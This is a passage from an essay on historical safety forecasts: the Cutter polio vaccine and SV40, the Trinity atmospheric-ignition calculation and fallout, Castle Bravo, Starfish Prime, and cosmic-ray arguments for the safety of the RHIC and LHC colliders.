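The licence was also less disastrous than its reputation suggests. By late May about 5.4 million children had received vaccine. If the vaccine halved a paralytic rate of 50 in 100,000, it would prevent about 1,350 cases in a year. The true number was probably lower, because that rate came from high-risk areas and most children had received only one injection, but even a number several times lower would exceed the 158 cases that Cutter caused. Officials could have made roughly this calculation on 12 April, and it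 supports vaccinating children that spring.

This does not support the way the government introduced the vaccine. It could have tested every lot in a few weeks, just as the director of a plant with a cracked vessel could have ordered a repair. After suspending vaccination on 7 May, the government inspected the factories, cleared the first lots within a week and agreed stricter rules with all six companies by 27 May. An inspection of that length in April would have finished before the summer epidemics.

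The Public Health Service defended itself by saying that medical progress always involves some risk, and that new data required changes to procedures that had looked sound months earlier. This is a reasonable plea against hindsight where the data were new, but the failed lots dated from March 1954, thirteen months before the vaccine was licensed.

### SV40

In 1960 researchers found that the monkey kidney cultures used to grow poliovirus often carried another virus, which they named simian virus 40 (SV40). The formaldehyde used to inactivate the poliovirus had not always killed it. Between 1955 and 1963 perhaps 10 to 30 million Americans received polio vaccine that contained SV40. Eddy had already found that extracts of monkey kidney caused tumours in hamsters, and SV40 proved to be the cause.

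Nobody had counted SV40 contamination among the risks of the trial or the licence. Every safety test was for poliovirus, and SV40 does no visible damage to the rhesus monkey cells that the laboratories used, so a larger sample would not have helped. Even if Salk's line had been exactly right about poliovirus, the vaccine would still have carried live SV40. The trial followed children for months, too short a time to reveal a cancer that takes decades to develop.

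Studies of people who received the vaccine have found no clear rise in cancer, though in 2002 the US Institute of Medicine judged the evidence too weak to settle the question. In 1954 the officials knew the vaccine was grown in kidney tissue from wild animals, and they could have allowed for the risk of an unknown virus.

Allowing for a hidden harm would probably not have changed the decision to vaccinate. Cornfield and colleagues put a child's chance of developing polio by the age of 24 at about 800 in 100,000. If the vaccine halved that risk and its protection lasted, which nobody yet knew, a hidden harm as serious as polio would have had to affect more than 1 in 250 vaccinated children for refusal to be the better choice.

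## Nuclear tests whose safety calculations can be checked against results

The officials who licensed Salk's vaccine trusted a projection that nobody could check by measurement beyond the third day. American physicists who tested nuclear weapons also had to extrapolate well beyond their measurements, but each explosion soon showed whether a forecast had been right. Trinity in 1945, Castle Bravo in 1954 and Starfish Prime in 1962 all had official forecasts of harm that can be compared with what happened.

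### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In the summer of 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley to work out how to build an atomic bomb. One of them, Edward Teller, asked whether the heat of the explosion might start nuclear reactions in the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If that energy heated the neighbouring air enough to make more nuclei fuse, the reaction would spread through the whole atmosphere.

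Robert Oppenheimer, who would soon direct the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was alarmed enough to take a train to Michigan to see his superior, Arthur Compton, who was on holiday there. Teller recalled in an interview for Web of Stories that Compton later used the danger as one of his main arguments for giving the bomb work its own site. Meanwhile Hans Bethe, the group's authority on fusion, did the calculation and found ignition "incredibly unlikely", as he told the science writer John Horgan in 1991. Horgan prints the full interview in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*.

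The reaction that worried Teller most turns two nitrogen nuclei into a magnesium nucleus and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus), and releases up to 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV). Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they are both positively charged, so they fuse only when they collide very fast, as they do in extremely hot gas. But the gas also loses energy, because its electrons give off X-rays as they swerve past the nuclei, and the X-rays escape through the surrounding air. The reaction can spread only if fusion supplies energy faster than the X-rays carry it away.

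Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out this comparison in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602, in August 1946. For each nitrogen nucleus, the energy gained per second is

½ × N × ⟨σv⟩ × 17.7 MeV

N is the number of nitrogen nuclei in a cubic centimetre of air, about 4 × 10¹⁹. The cross section σ is the size of the target one nucleus presents to another, v is the speed at which they meet, and the brackets mean an average over all the collisions in the gas. The three physicists divided the energy lost to X-rays by the energy gained from fusion and called the result the safety factor. When it is above 1, the air cools faster than fusion can heat it.

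Nobody had measured σ. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, explain that Teller and his colleagues estimated it from the size of the nucleus, which gave 2 barns (2 × 10⁻²⁴ square centimetres). In one version of the calculation they assumed that any two nuclei that touched would react, however slowly they were moving, and that every reaction released the full 17.7 MeV. Both assumptions exaggerate the danger, but the safety factor still stayed above 1. Its lowest value was about 1.6, at a temperature just above 10 MeV, where by the formula each nitrogen nucleus would gain about 1.3 MeV per microsecond and lose about 2.1.

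A margin of 1.6 would be alarming if a bomb could heat enough air to 10 MeV. The heated region must be large enough to retain the energy that fusion releases, and the report considered a ball of air 57 metres in radius. Such a ball contains about 3 × 10³¹ nitrogen nuclei, and heating them would take an average of 15 MeV each, or about 5 × 10³² MeV in all. The Trinity bomb released about 5 × 10²⁶ MeV, so heating the ball would take nearly a million such bombs, even if all their energy went into the nitrogen. Wiescher and Langanke put the air around a real explosion at a few million degrees, more than 10,000 times cooler than 10 MeV, and nitrogen nuclei hardly ever fuse at that temperature.

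Konopinski, Marvin and Teller ended their report by saying it was unreasonable to expect the reaction to spread, but they allowed a "distant possibility" that the air might burn in some less simple way. They added that even a fire that died out within a few hundred metres might contaminate the whole world. Because the argument was complicated and had no good experimental basis, they called for more work. Teller was already thinking about hydrogen bombs, which would be far more powerful.

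Several years later, Oak Ridge National Laboratory built a cyclotron, a type of particle accelerator, to measure how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse. It began running in 1952, the year the United States tested its first hydrogen device. Alexander Zucker, the young physicist in charge, was never told directly why the government wanted the measurements. In *The Manhattan Project and the Development of Nuclear Astrophysics* (2024), Wiescher says that Zucker confirmed Teller's estimate, which had been crude but was most likely a reliable upper limit. Wiescher and Langanke say that the measured probability of fusion was smaller than Teller had assumed. In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, two physicists at the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalculated the problem and concluded that neither the air nor the sea could be made to explode. The oceans would have to contain twenty times as much deuterium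 (heavy hydrogen) as they do, and even then it would take a bomb of 20 million megatons to set them off.

These later results show that the physicists were right in 1945, but the physicists did not have them at the time, and LA-602 is dated thirteen months after Trinity. Konopinski and Teller are said to have written an earlier report in 1943. Anyone judging the decision to test from the published record therefore has to assume that the physicists' reasoning was much the same before the test as after it. Bethe's recollections suggest that it was. However, in October 1945 Teller told Enrico Fermi that the first test had been riskier than a hydrogen bomb would be, because the physicists had been extrapolating further from known facts.

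### The "three in a million" figure

Popular accounts often say that Compton allowed the test because the chance of destroying the world was less than three in a million. The figure comes from a 1959 article by the novelist Pearl Buck in *The American Weekly*, a Sunday newspaper supplement, written after she interviewed Compton. According to her article, as quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance had been more than three in a million, and the calculation came out "slightly less".

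The probability may be the only new detail in Buck's interview. Compton had told the story three years earlier in his memoir, *Atomic Quest*, where he gave no number but wrote that nobody must ever build the bombs unless Oppenheimer's team firmly concluded that they could not explode the air or the sea. Philip Ball, in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, notes that many of Buck's quotations repeat the memoir almost word for word, and wonders how much of the interview took place.

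Bethe said that Buck, who had no scientific training, had completely misunderstood Compton. He also told Horgan that Compton never saw Bethe's calculations or Konopinski's better ones. Bethe's memory was imperfect, since he dated the interview to about 1947, twelve years too early. But the physics supports him, because the calculation compares two rates and produces a ratio such as 1.6, not a probability. To get a probability, somebody would have had to estimate how likely the physicists were to be wrong about cross sections, X-rays or something they had not thought of, and there is no sign that anybody did. It would also be a strange coincidence if such an estimate fell just below the limit Compton had chosen.

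The number changed further as writers repeated it. Horgan's addendum to the interview gives it as "one in three million", one-ninth of the earlier risk. In 2025 Max Tegmark and three students proposed that AI developers make a similar calculation before releasing very advanced systems, and PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* used the smaller figure in reporting the proposal. Neither figure is good evidence of what anyone believed in 1945.

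If the risk had been three in a million, the expected toll would have been about 7,000 deaths among the roughly 2.3 billion people then alive, without counting the generations who would never be born. Compton told Buck that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind. By that standard, even his own reported limit looks too high.

Bethe also sounded more certain as the years passed. Soon after the war, according to Time, he told a Senate committee that ignition "seems extremely unlikely". In a 1946 article, reissued as Bethe (2020), he wrote that calculations showed no danger from any bomb then in existence. By the 1970s he was calling ignition "simply impossible", and in 1991 he called the idea "absolute nonsense". Zucker's measurements gave him a good reason to become more certain, but thirty years without a fire could have had the same effect. He also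 told Horgan that the matter had been absolutely clear before Trinity, which is the kind of memory hindsight bias would produce. A memo from July 1945 would show how sure he was at the time.

### Trinity's forecast about fallout

Physicists made a second, much less discussed safety forecast for Trinity, about fallout. An explosion near the ground sucks up soil, which falls back coated with radioactive debris. About three weeks before the test, Oppenheimer wrote that even on the most extreme assumptions no community would receive serious doses, and that in his opinion nobody outside the controlled area would "be measurably exposed" (letter quoted in Carr 2021, *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn*).

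In a rehearsal in May, the team blew up about 100 tons of TNT laced with radioactive material. An estimated 98% of the material went up into the sky, much more than predicted. Carr describes how the planners prepared in case the forecast for Trinity was wrong too. They assigned 144 soldiers and 140 vehicles to evacuate nearby residents and wrote a false press release about exploding gas shells to explain the evacuation.

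Oppenheimer was wrong. On 16 July monitors followed the cloud and found fallout on inhabited ranch land to the north-east, where cattle later developed burns. The army judged the readings tolerable, so it evacuated nobody, and it did not tell the ranchers about the fallout. Still, having a plan in case the forecast was wrong was much better than relying on the forecast alone. The next test that ended in disaster had a much weaker plan for mistakes.

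### Castle Bravo

The United States set off Castle Bravo, its first test of a hydrogen bomb small enough to carry in an aircraft, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands on 1 March 1954. Wellerstein (2014), in *Castle Bravo at 60*, gives the expected yield as 6 megatons, equal to 6 million tons of TNT, but the bomb produced 15 megatons. Newspapers reported roughly the right figures within weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Experiment in Annihilation* reproduces an early account that cites a report of 7 April 1954, with four to six megatons expected and about fourteen obtained.

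The mistake concerned the bomb's two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, the nucleus splits into helium and tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers chose the fuel for this reaction. They expected lithium-7, which made up about 60% of the lithium, to contribute almost nothing. But a fast enough neutron also splits lithium-7 into helium and tritium, and it knocks out another neutron as well. That reaction absorbs about 2.5 MeV, and neutrons from fusion carry about 14 MeV. Bravo therefore made far more tritium than its designers had expected, and the extra neutrons split more of the uranium around the fuel.

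Writers often say that the designers ignored lithium-7. Wellerstein doubts this in a comment under *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013). The laboratory was already planning to test fuel made mostly of lithium-7, so somebody must have estimated how it would burn, and he thinks they expected poor results. A reader had asked him about a story in Lorna Arnold's *Britain and the H-Bomb*, in which Los Alamos realised its error and sent a warning that arrived too late. Wellerstein had not come across the story and found it curious. If it is true, the laboratory knew of the error but the people who fired the bomb did not, which would shift the blame from the physics to the late warning.

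If Bravo had yielded the predicted 6 megatons, the fallout accident would have been smaller but would still have happened. Two-thirds of Bravo's energy, 10 megatons, came from fission, which produces most of the radioactive debris. A 6-megaton bomb with the same proportion would have produced 4 megatons of fission. Doses on Rongelap, the nearest inhabited atoll, would have been roughly 40% as high, or about 70 roentgens (a unit of radiation exposure) instead of 175. This scaling is crude, since a smaller cloud doesn't rise as high and meets different winds. But 70 roentgens is about eighteen times the 3.9 that the task force allowed its own personnel for the whole operation.

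According to the Defense Nuclear Agency's 1982 history of the test series, forecasters reported at midnight that the winds at 20,000 feet were heading for Rongelap, and the task force went ahead with Bravo six and a half hours later. Wellerstein writes that the wind changed and carried the fallout over inhabited atolls, which makes the planners seem less at fault. The commanders could have waited for better winds or moved the people first. In 1946 the Navy had moved the people of Rongelap away as a precaution before testing two bombs at Bikini, each with less than one two-hundredth of the yield expected from Bravo.

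Part of the reason for the change was an earlier test that had ended well. In November 1952 the first hydrogen device, Ivy Mike, exploded on a coral reef with a yield of 10.4 megatons. Its fallout blew north over open sea, but the monitors were on islands to the south. Wellerstein says that many planners believed afterward that Mike had produced little fallout, when it had produced a great deal. Mike was a near miss recorded as a success, which made Bravo look safer. Planners could have noticed this with existing methods. Teams in Nevada had mapped fallout downwind of several tests since 1951, but at sea they mapped only the upwind side.

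The doses below are the estimates that American doctors made soon afterwards, except for the Japanese crew, whose dose comes from Japanese studies.

| Group | People | Estimated dose from outside the body (roentgens) | Left the fallout area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rongelap | 64 | 175 | 3 March |
| Rongelap people on nearby Ailinginae | 18 | 69 | 3 March |
| American servicemen on Rongerik | 28 | 78 | 2 March |
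| Utirik | 157 | 14 | 4 March |
| Crew of the *Lucky Dragon* | 23 | At least 170 | Sailed home, arriving 14 March |

Fallout reached Rongelap within hours as a white powder, and children played in it. Many people there vomited, lost hair and developed skin burns. The figures leave out the radioactive iodine that people swallowed, which concentrated in the thyroid. Most of the Rongelap children who were under ten at the time later developed thyroid growths. The *Lucky Dragon*, a Japanese tuna boat, was outside the Americans' announced danger zone. Its radio operator, Aikichi Kuboyama, died in September 1954, and doctors have since disagreed about how much his treatment contributed to his death.

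Wellerstein concluded in 2013 that the disaster was "utterly avoidable" even with the uncertainty about yield and weather. That is right about the radiation but not about the yield, because the designers made a mistake about an untested reaction, and tests are meant to reveal such mistakes. The task force, however, chose to set off a bomb of uncertain size on a coral reef, with people downwind and no plan to move them beforehand. Coral shatters into heavy particles that fall back to earth quickly. If the wind had turned north that morning, the choice would have been just as bad, but Bravo would probably appear in histories only as the test that proved lithium fuel worked.

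### Starfish Prime

On 9 July 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead 400 kilometres above Johnston Island in the Pacific, in a test called Starfish Prime. There is so little air at that height that an explosion makes almost no blast wave. But the fission debris keeps emitting fast electrons, which the Earth's magnetic field can trap. Each trapped electron spirals along a magnetic field line, bounces back where the field grows stronger near the poles, and drifts eastward around the planet. Within hours a single explosion can fill a shell around the Earth with radiation. The Van Allen belts, which the physicist James Van Allen had discovered four years earlier, are similar shells of natural electrons and protons.

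In the spring of 1962 official scientists predicted that Starfish would disturb the natural radiation belts only slightly and briefly. They had evidence from Operation Argus, in which the United States set off three small bombs high above the South Atlantic in 1958 to see whether the Earth's magnetic field would trap electrons. It did, and the artificial belts faded within weeks. British astronomers, among them Bernard Lovell of the Jodrell Bank observatory, protested that Starfish might disrupt the natural belts before anybody had properly studied them. President Kennedy told reporters in May that Van Allen expected no effect on the belt, and joked that the belt was Van Allen's.

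The explosion trapped far more electrons than officially forecast, and some remained five years later. The electrons wore out satellites' solar cells. Two US Navy satellites, Transit 4B and TRAAC, stopped transmitting within about five weeks. The radiation also badly damaged Ariel 1, Britain's first satellite, and harmed others. Telstar 1, launched the day after the test, began to fail in November, although Soviet high-altitude tests that autumn had added to its radiation dose. Glenn Seaborg, then chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later wrote that the result contradicted all the commission's predictions. The electromagnetic pulse was also stronger than expected and put out some streetlights in Hawaii, about 1,400 kilometres away.

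Argus was a poor guide to Starfish because each of its bombs yielded less than 2 kilotons, and Starfish was roughly 800 times as powerful. Lovell's objection was sound however the test turned out, because a government was about to alter something that other countries also used and that scientists had known about for only four years. The government could have tested a bomb of a few tens of kilotons first. After Starfish it became more cautious and cancelled a planned explosion at a much greater height.

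Starfish did far less harm than Bravo. It destroyed equipment and spoiled some measurements, but it is not known to have killed anybody. A defender could argue that what the military learned about fighting in space was worth the loss of a few satellites. That argument would be stronger if the officials had weighed that loss beforehand, but their forecast suggests that they had not expected to lose any.

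### Keeping score

The official forecasts from the three tests make a short list.

| Test | Official forecast | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity | The air will not ignite | It did not | Right |
| Trinity | Nobody outside the controlled area will be measurably exposed | Fallout on inhabited ranch land | Wrong |
| Castle Bravo | About 6 megatons | 15 megatons | Wrong by a factor of 2.5 |
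| Castle Bravo | Nobody on the nearby atolls needs to move beforehand | 239 islanders and 28 servicemen in the fallout | Wrong |
| Starfish Prime | A slight and brief change to the radiation belts | Electrons trapped for years and satellites lost | Wrong |

Only one of the five forecasts was right, and the other four understated the harm. But these tests are famous largely because their forecasts were wrong, and a fairer sample would include every bomb in a series. Of the six bombs in the Castle series, four exceeded their original predictions. One of these, Romeo, yielded 11 megatons against a predicted 4, exceeding its forecast by a slightly larger factor than Bravo. A fifth, Nectar, came close to its forecast, and the sixth, Koon, produced about a tenth of what its designers expected. The physicists of 1954 were therefore bad at predicting the yield of new hydrogen bombs, in both directions,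 and Bravo's error was not unusual.

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher who studies risks to humanity, writes in *The Precipice* (2020) that scientists got one of two major early thermonuclear calculations right and the other wrong. They were right that a nuclear explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Ord says it would be a mistake to infer a 50% chance of ignition, but he thinks the record was not reliable enough to stake the future on.

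Comparing Bravo's mistaken yield prediction with Bethe and Konopinski's calculation is unfair. Bravo's designers needed an accurate number, so an error in either direction would count against them. Bethe and Konopinski needed only to show that one quantity was larger than another, and they could choose every doubtful assumption to make disaster look more likely. They used a geometric cross section for every collision, which left little room for the truth to be worse than the calculation.

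Bravo still bears on the ignition calculation, because its designers wrongly dismissed a reaction that mattered. Wiescher and Langanke point out that Konopinski, Marvin and Teller also missed a reaction in LA-602, in which neutrons from a bomb turn nitrogen into radioactive carbon-14. By the 1960s nuclear tests had doubled the share of carbon-14 in the atmosphere. The omission did not matter for ignition, since the reaction uses up a neutron and releases little energy, but it shows that competent physicists could overlook a reaction in the air as well as in a bomb. If Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had underestimated the energy from fusion by Bravo's factor of 2.5, the lowest safety factor would have dropped from 1.6 to about 0.64, and air at 10 MeV could have burned. Their conclusion would still have held, because it depended much more on no bomb being able to heat enough air to 10 MeV than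 on the often-quoted safety factor.

A closer match for Ord's pair comes from Berkeley in 1942, where the same people were working on both problems. Bethe told Horgan that they thought an atomic bomb might very easily ignite liquid deuterium, the fuel for a hydrogen bomb. They later found that it was very difficult. That mistake also came from the theory of fusion in hot matter, but it overestimated how easily the fuel would burn. Someone who learned only that the group tended to make such overestimates should have become slightly less worried about the air igniting.

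Ord's conclusion still holds in a weaker form despite these objections. A record of large errors is a good reason to allow for argument failure, the possibility that the calculation itself is wrong, and to ask for an independent check before a test that could kill everyone. The Harvard physicist Percy Bridgman made a similar point in 1946, before the Navy's underwater test at Bikini. He admitted he was no expert on nuclear reactions, but he thought the argument for running even a slight risk of such a catastrophe was extremely weak. Wiescher quotes the admiral in charge, who assured the public that the bomb would not turn the sea to gas or destroy gravity. The admiral was right about the sea, but he joked about the danger instead of explaining why the test was safe.

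### The decision to test at Trinity

Trinity, an explosion of about 20 kilotons, did not ignite the air. If the risk had been three in a million, the chance of that result would have been 99.9997%, so anyone who believed that estimate before the test had no reason to abandon it afterward. Wiescher and Langanke say that the Soviet Union's 50-megaton bomb of 1961 made it experimentally clear that the conditions for ignition had not been reached, but that result covers only that bomb. Zucker's cross sections are much better evidence about whether the next bomb would ignite the air, because they explain why the earlier ones did not.

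Risking ignition was defensible given what the physicists knew in July 1945. Bethe and Konopinski had each worked on the problem, the assumptions tended to overstate the danger, and the bomb was far too small to heat enough air. A measurement would have been better, but it required a purpose-built accelerator, and the first one started running seven years later. The obvious fault is that Compton, who is supposed to have set the condition for going ahead, apparently never read the calculation that met it. Someone from outside Los Alamos should have checked it for omissions.

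The reasons for hurrying were weaker than they had been. Compton had weighed the danger against a German bomb, but Germany had surrendered ten weeks before the test. Carr describes how the timetable depended partly on the Potsdam conference, because President Truman wanted to know whether he had a working weapon before he negotiated with Stalin. Hurrying did not add to the danger if the chance of ignition was effectively zero, but if anyone seriously believed it was three in a million, a few more weeks of checking would have been a minor delay.

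The hurry mattered more for the fallout. Rain could have brought the debris down in one place, and a storm was passing over the site on the night of the test. The team delayed for an hour and a half and then fired. The ranchers had no say because secrecy prevented anyone from telling them about the decision. Like the residents beside the cracked vessel, they were put at risk so that others could meet a deadline. They were still living on the contaminated land when newspapers announced that the test had been a success.

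## Particle colliders and arguments from natural cosmic rays

The physicists who asked whether the Trinity test would ignite the air had no earlier explosion of that kind to study. When physicists built large particle colliders half a century later, they had better evidence, because cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years. This is a strong reason to think the colliders were safe, but the argument has gaps, and years of running the colliders without a disaster have done almost nothing to close them.

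A collider smashes beams of particles into each other at close to the speed of light. The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island, began colliding gold nuclei in 2000. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at the European physics laboratory CERN near Geneva, began colliding protons in 2009 and also collides lead nuclei. Before each machine started, some people feared that it would destroy the Earth.

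### What people feared

In July 1999 *Scientific American* printed a letter about whether RHIC might create a black hole. The physicist Frank Wilczek wrote a reply to calm fears, but he added that the machine might conceivably produce another exotic object, a strangelet. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) recounts that he called a strangelet disaster "not plausible" and that the press took up the story anyway. Brookhaven's director then asked four physicists, including Wilczek, to review the danger.

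Strangelets are hypothetical particles that would contain many strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks that make up ordinary nuclei. A stable, negatively charged strangelet could attract a nucleus, absorb it, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. It might eventually turn the whole Earth into a ball about 100 metres in radius. A positively charged strangelet would be harmless, because electrons would surround it as they surround a nucleus and keep other nuclei away.

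Vacuum decay would be worse. Empty space may not be in its lowest energy state, and a violent enough collision might shift a tiny region into a lower one. The change would spread at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached.

The fear about the LHC was that it would make microscopic black holes. According to Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC is far too weak to do this, but in some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity is much stronger at tiny distances, so the LHC might make one. Physicists expect any such black hole to evaporate almost instantly by Hawking radiation, which nobody has observed directly. One that did not evaporate might settle inside the Earth and slowly consume it.

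### The argument from cosmic rays

Cosmic rays are mostly atomic nuclei that reach the Earth from space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can provide. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, CERN's official assessment, worked out how many of them match the LHC. About 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ such rays strike each square centimetre of the Earth every second. The Earth's surface covers 5 × 10¹⁸ square centimetres, and the planet is about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. The total is

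5 × 10⁻¹⁴ × 5 × 10¹⁸ × 1.4 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 3.5 × 10²²

The LHC was due to produce about 10¹⁷ proton collisions in each of its two main detectors. Cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme on Earth more than 100,000 times. The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area, so they have produced the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes there, and about 10³¹ across the stars of the visible universe.

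The cosmic-ray argument is strongest against vacuum decay, because a bubble of new vacuum would spread no matter how fast the collision that started it was moving. In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Brookhaven's reviewers Jaffe, Busza and colleagues estimate that about 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions between iron nuclei have occurred near enough for their effects to have reached us. RHIC planned 2 × 10¹¹ collisions over ten years, so its chance of triggering vacuum decay is at most about 2 × 10⁻³⁶. Even if only nuclei as heavy as gold could trigger it, the limit rises only to 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

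Strangelets and black holes are harder to rule out because a collider can leave them almost at rest, whereas those made by cosmic rays would be moving fast. Particles in a collider meet head-on, so their momentum can cancel. When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, the products carry on in the ray's direction, like the wreckage when a lorry hits a parked car. A fast strangelet would probably break up against other nuclei before it could start absorbing them, and a fast black hole with no electric charge might pass straight through the Earth.

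### Strangelets at RHIC

Jaffe and colleagues tried to allow for this difference. The Moon has no atmosphere and its surface contains iron, so iron nuclei from space have been striking iron there for about five billion years. Roughly 2 × 10²² of these collisions had RHIC's energy. They assumed that a strangelet was a million times less likely to come to rest intact on the Moon than at RHIC, which leaves 2 × 10¹⁶ effective trials. Because the Moon has survived, the chance of a dangerous strangelet in one collision is unlikely to be much more than 1 in 2 × 10¹⁶. RHIC's planned collisions would then carry a total risk of at most about 1 in 100,000.

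They thought the true limit was much lower, because strangelets should form more easily at lower energies, where the Moon has had many more collisions. But if only nuclei as heavy as gold could make strangelets, and only at RHIC's energy, the Moon gives no useful limit.

Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), in *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, avoided the problem of speed by considering cosmic rays that hit each other nearly head-on in space. Any slow strangelets from these collisions would drift in the surrounding gas until a star formed from it. A star like the Sun forms from about 10⁵⁷ cubic centimetres of gas. If each collision has a chance p of making a strangelet, the star would end up with about 10¹⁶ × p of them. Dar and colleagues assumed that one strangelet would be enough to blow up the star. A galaxy has at most about five supernovae every thousand years,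 and astronomers would have noticed if strangelets had raised this rate by half. p must therefore be below 10⁻¹⁹, which limits the risk from ten years of RHIC to 2 × 10⁻⁸, or 1 in 50 million.

This bound also has a gap, because a strangelet might last a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to stop in the material around RHIC and start growing, but decay in space long before a star formed around it. Jaffe and colleagues conceded that, on worst-case assumptions, there was no "totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the danger.

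Jaffe and colleagues relied mainly on theory. A disaster would require strange matter to be stable, small lumps of it to last long enough and carry a negative charge, and heavy-ion collisions to make them. They thought each of these unlikely. They estimated that RHIC would need about 10⁴⁶ collisions to make one negatively charged strangelet of a typical size, because the collisions are so hot that making a strangelet would be like producing an ice cube in a furnace. They also pointed out that the unusual assumptions needed to get around the cosmic-ray limits do not make dangerous strangelets any more likely.

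### Stable black holes at the LHC

Physicists had mostly assumed that any black hole produced at the LHC would evaporate. Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, asked what would happen if it did not.

Most microscopic black holes made in a collider would start with an electric charge. Cosmic rays would have made charged ones too, and the Earth and the Sun would have stopped them, since charged objects lose energy quickly in matter. The survival of the Earth and the Sun is therefore good evidence that stable charged black holes are harmless. A black hole could lose its charge, but the process depends on much the same physics as evaporation. A black hole could be both stable and neutral only if evaporation failed while this process still worked.

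Giddings and Mangano then supposed that this happened anyway. How fast the black hole would grow depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong, extra-dimensional form to the ordinary kind. If this distance is less than about 20 nanometres, the black hole would grow too slowly to do significant damage before the Sun dies. If it is more than about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast neutral ones. But astronomers see such stars that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges together cover every possible distance, so no value leaves the Earth in danger. Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest in the stars, so errors in their estimates should usually have made the danger look greater than it was.

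Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from stable microscopic black holes, and gave no probability. Ellis and colleagues adopted their reasoning in CERN's safety review. They also argued that the LHC was less likely than RHIC to make strangelets because its collisions would be at least as hot and would contain a lower density of protons and neutrons. Mangano co-wrote both documents, and four of the review's five authors worked in CERN's theory division. These ties are not evidence of a mistake, but they made the review a less independent check than it might have been.

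### Multiplying a small risk by everyone alive

Adrian Kent, a Cambridge physicist, accepted that the theoretical case might be good enough, but he objected to the claim that the cosmic-ray limits were reassuring by themselves. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003), he multiplied those limits by the six billion people then alive.

| Evidence and assumption | Limit on the risk from ten years of RHIC | Expected deaths at the limit |
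|---|---|---|
| Moon: iron makes strangelets at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.12 |
| Stars: strangelets destroy them quickly | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 120 |
| Stars: strangelets destroy them very slowly | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: only gold-like nuclei make strangelets, at lower energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 12,000 |
| Moon: iron makes strangelets, only at RHIC's energy | 10⁻⁵ | 60,000 |
| Moon: only gold-like nuclei make strangelets, only at RHIC's energy | None | 6 billion |

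If running RHIC had carried a 1 in 50 million risk of destroying the Earth, it would have been about as bad as an experiment certain to kill 120 people, which no government would have approved. Kent thought it would have been even worse, because destroying the Earth would also prevent the lives of all future generations.

De Rújula told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. His objection would be fair if Kent had claimed that RHIC would kill 120 people on average. A limit is the highest risk the evidence doesn't rule out, and Kent stressed that the true risk might well be zero. But anyone who says the limit alone is reassuring must be willing to run the experiment even if the risk is that high, and Kent was right that nobody should accept that risk.

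The physicists also misread their own numbers. Dar and colleagues said it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years". Under their own limit, the expected number of dangerous strangelets over that run could be as high as one, which means up to a 63% chance of destroying the Earth. The first version of the Brookhaven review described a limit of about 1 in 10,000 as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent complained, the reviewers removed the phrase and said that they would not try to decide what risk was acceptable. As Kent understood it, the US government had authorised RHIC partly on the strength of the first version, and Brookhaven's website still directed readers to that version in 2003.

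Kent proposed a stricter standard based on British policy for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the risk of an accident that would typically kill about five people below one in a million a year. If the acceptable probability is inversely proportional to the number of deaths, the limit for killing everyone is about 10⁻¹⁵ a year. Some officials at CERN and Brookhaven preferred to compare the risk with that of an asteroid causing human extinction, about 10⁻⁹ a year. Kent replied that an unavoidable natural danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. Spread over ten years, Dar and colleagues' main limit is 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year, about twice the asteroid risk, so by itself it would not meet even that standard.

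Kent thought that more theoretical work and some cautious preliminary experiments could have lowered the limits on the risk considerably. This would have delayed learning about quarks, but the delay mattered little given that everyone on Earth was exposed to whatever risk there was. Starting RHIC was still defensible on the theoretical evidence, but the public had heard an overstated version of a weaker argument.

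### The age of the Earth as evidence

Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, raised the problem of observer selection. The problem matters little for the arguments from the Moon and distant stars, because people could have survived the destruction of either and noticed it. It matters most for vacuum decay, which would arrive at the speed of light and leave nobody to see it.

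They argued instead from the Earth's late formation, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. Using a model of when habitable planets form, they estimated the minimum average interval between such catastrophes in any one place. It is 2.5 billion years at 95% confidence, the figure mentioned earlier, but only 1.1 billion years at 99.9% confidence. They took from the Brookhaven review that these events happen naturally at least 1,000 times as often as accelerators would cause them, which put the accelerator risk at no more than 10⁻¹² a year.

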